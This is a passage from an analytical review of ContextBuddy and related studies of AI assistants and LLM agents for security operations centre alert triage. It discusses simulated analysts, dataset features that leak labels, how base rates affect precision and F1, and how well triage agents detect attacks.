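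Every simulated analyst kept whichever decision it was more confident in. Real analysts follow no fixed rule, and their confidence may be a poor guide to whether they are right. One of the three weakest participants in Moosmann and colleagues' study was highly confident and finished in 18 minutes without examining details such as the addresses and domains involved.

Finally, ContextBuddy learned from the same simulated analysts that it later helped. They shared one set of categories, and every demonstration recorded exactly what the analyst had requested. Records of real analysts are messier and reflect what they overlook as well as what they do well. The interns almost never searched for an alert's history, so an assistant that imitated them would almost never suggest it. Kersten and colleagues' tool offered the search because its designers thought it useful, and one analyst then found that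 an alert had fired 142 times before.

A SOC could train the assistant only on its best investigations, but it would need a way to identify them. Choosing the ones that reached the right decision is not enough if most right decisions come with wrong or vague reasons, as they did in Moosmann and colleagues' study.

### Features that give away the label

Researchers staged the attacks in both datasets. Staged attacks can differ from harmless traffic in ways that have little to do with attacking, such as which machine sent them, which port they targeted, or when they ran. A classifier can learn these differences and score well without learning to recognise attacks.

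The destination port is a known example. Classifiers given only the port can separate attacks from harmless traffic in ten widely used intrusion datasets, with accuracies between 70% and 100% on class-balanced samples. Real analysts use ports too, since a port usually indicates the service involved. But a port becomes a misleading clue when nearly all the traffic to it in a dataset happens to be hostile, which would not be true of a working network.

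Timestamps are harder to justify as context. UNSW-NB15 records when each flow started and ended, and simulated analysts could apparently request these times. The traffic comes from two sessions in early 2015, and attacks were much more frequent in the second. A classifier that learned the dates could therefore assign a higher probability of attack to every flow in the second session. In a SOC, the time of day can be useful context (a login at 3 a.m., for example), but the dates of these sessions cannot help analysts judge new alerts.

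If a feature reveals the label, its effect on ContextBuddy's results depends on whether analysts have it from the start or must request it. On HIKARI-2021, simulated analysts had the source and destination ports before they requested anything. If the ports revealed many labels, the analysts would already do well alone and suggestions could add little, which would fit their F1 of at least 0.96. If the revealing feature is in a category that analysts must request, the assistant can learn to suggest that category, and the gain will look larger than it would in a SOC. Timestamps could have had this effect on UNSW-NB15. Singh and colleagues could test both possibilities by removing ports and timestamps and retraining everything.

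The labels also differ from those in a SOC. HIKARI-2021 counts probing as an attack, and UNSW-NB15 counts reconnaissance as one. At the commercial SOC, analysts dismissed harmless scans and failed attacks, and 114 of the 178 alerts they should have dismissed were in the scan category. A simulated analyst that learned to flag every probe would score well on the datasets but would escalate many alerts needlessly at this SOC.

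### A small rise in false alarms

Attacks are also far more common in test data than in a SOC. Kersten and colleagues collected over 300,000 alerts in 17 days and still had to plant the attacks they wanted to study.

How much this matters is clear from the formula for precision. If π is the share of alerts that are attacks, r is recall and f is the share of harmless alerts that the analyst takes for attacks, then

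precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an assistant raises recall from 80% to 90%, while f rises from 0.5% to 0.9%. (These numbers are invented, but both values of f fit the description "below 1%" in ContextBuddy's abstract.) The table gives the results for 10,000 alerts, first in a test set where half are attacks and then in a SOC where one in 1,000 is:

| | Test set, alone | Test set, assisted | SOC, alone | SOC, assisted |
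|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks found | 4,000 | 4,500 | 8 | 9 |
| Attacks missed | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 1 |
| False alarms | 25 | 45 | 50 | 90 |
| Precision | 99% | 99% | 14% | 9% |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The analyst's behaviour changes in the same way in both settings, but F1 rises in the test set and falls in the SOC. In the test set, the analyst detects 500 more attacks and raises 20 more false alarms, whereas in the SOC the analyst detects only one more attack and raises 40 more false alarms. Finding that attack may well be worth 40 needless escalations, but a SOC manager who had seen only the test results would not expect so many for each additional attack detected.

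The simulation gives mixed evidence on whether suggestions would increase or reduce false alarms. Suggestions reduced false alarms on HIKARI-2021. On UNSW-NB15, ten of the 13 reversals were new false alarms, but suggestions may have corrected more false alarms than they caused, so the total may not have risen. A SOC could estimate the effect by combining the simulation's recall and false-alarm rates with the share of attacks among its own alerts. The F1 and precision from the test data would not apply to those alerts.

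### How analysts use language models

ContextBuddy leaves the decision to the analyst, which still matches how many analysts use AI. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Singh and others, which found that analysts use language models mainly to understand what they are looking at and seldom to decide on an alert. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that practitioners see AI as an addition to their work and not as an autonomous system.

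Newer tools do more than suggest context. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) describes an agent for a university SOC that searches the logs, looks up addresses and drafts a report with a verdict, which an analyst can correct. Two researchers working as entry-level analysts handled eight tickets both with and without the agent. The paper reports an average time saving of about 40%, which matches the average over the seven tickets on which the agent saved time. Total time over all eight fell by 36%. These times don't show whether the decisions were right.

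The order of the two attempts made a large difference. When the researchers worked manually first, the agent reduced the time by 56%, but when they used the agent first, it was only 4% faster than the manual attempt that followed. The second attempt was easier because the researchers already knew the ticket, a problem simulated analysts don't have.

Such an agent takes over the analyst's task of choosing context one category at a time. It is now the closest real counterpart to a simulated analyst, because it starts from an alert, requests information step by step, and decides when it has enough. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of organising such an agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to attacks. The tests used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, so newer models might do better. The best method, which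 allowed at most three searches before a decision, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. Under one method, the agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched the wrong place or time. Simulated analysts never got an empty result, because every category they requested contained data about the flow. A more realistic simulation would return no data for some requests.

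Two of the methods had the agent review its decision before finishing:

| Type of review | Corrections | Reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticising its own decision | 16 | 79 | −5 points |
| Answering its own checking questions | 25 | 132 | −9 points |

ContextBuddy's simulated analysts did the opposite, making many more corrections than reversals. One likely reason is that they received new data before deciding again. When the agent criticised its own decisions, it made 74 of its 95 revisions without any new record. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it, and a third either decides or asks for more evidence. The system missed only 3.1% of attack alerts, and the third agent made 31 corrections and no reversals.

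These figures may not carry over to a SOC. Tsegai and colleagues designed the new system after studying failures on the same alerts they used to test it. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in that test set and none of the harmless ones. Someone who knew this could escalate everything from those two rules, dismiss the rest, and reach an F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the new system. Most of the alerts counted as missed attacks were traces of an attacker scanning a website, which the analysts in Kersten and colleagues' field study might have dismissed too.

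Chen and colleagues used alerts from a large company's SOC rather than staged attacks, with its analysts' own decisions as labels. They had a language model write triage instructions from past alerts and revise them until an agent following them caught every threat in a set of 100 alerts. They did this for four types of alert, then tested the agent on 150 later alerts of each type. It caught every threat in three of the types but only 80.7% in the fourth. One of the later sets contained just five threats. A perfect score on that set is weak evidence, because an agent that caught 55% of such threats on average would catch all five about one time in 20.

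The drop to 80.7% shows a risk for any assistant that learns from past investigations. Chen and colleagues point out that a SOC's standards change. For example, an address that once required escalation can become harmless because the company has blocked it. ContextBuddy's "historical" and "new" alerts came from the same fixed datasets, so the simulation can't show how quickly its suggestions would go out of date. Chen and colleagues' solution is to keep checking a sample of the alerts the agent has closed, and to rewrite its instructions from recent alerts as soon as a check finds a missed threat.
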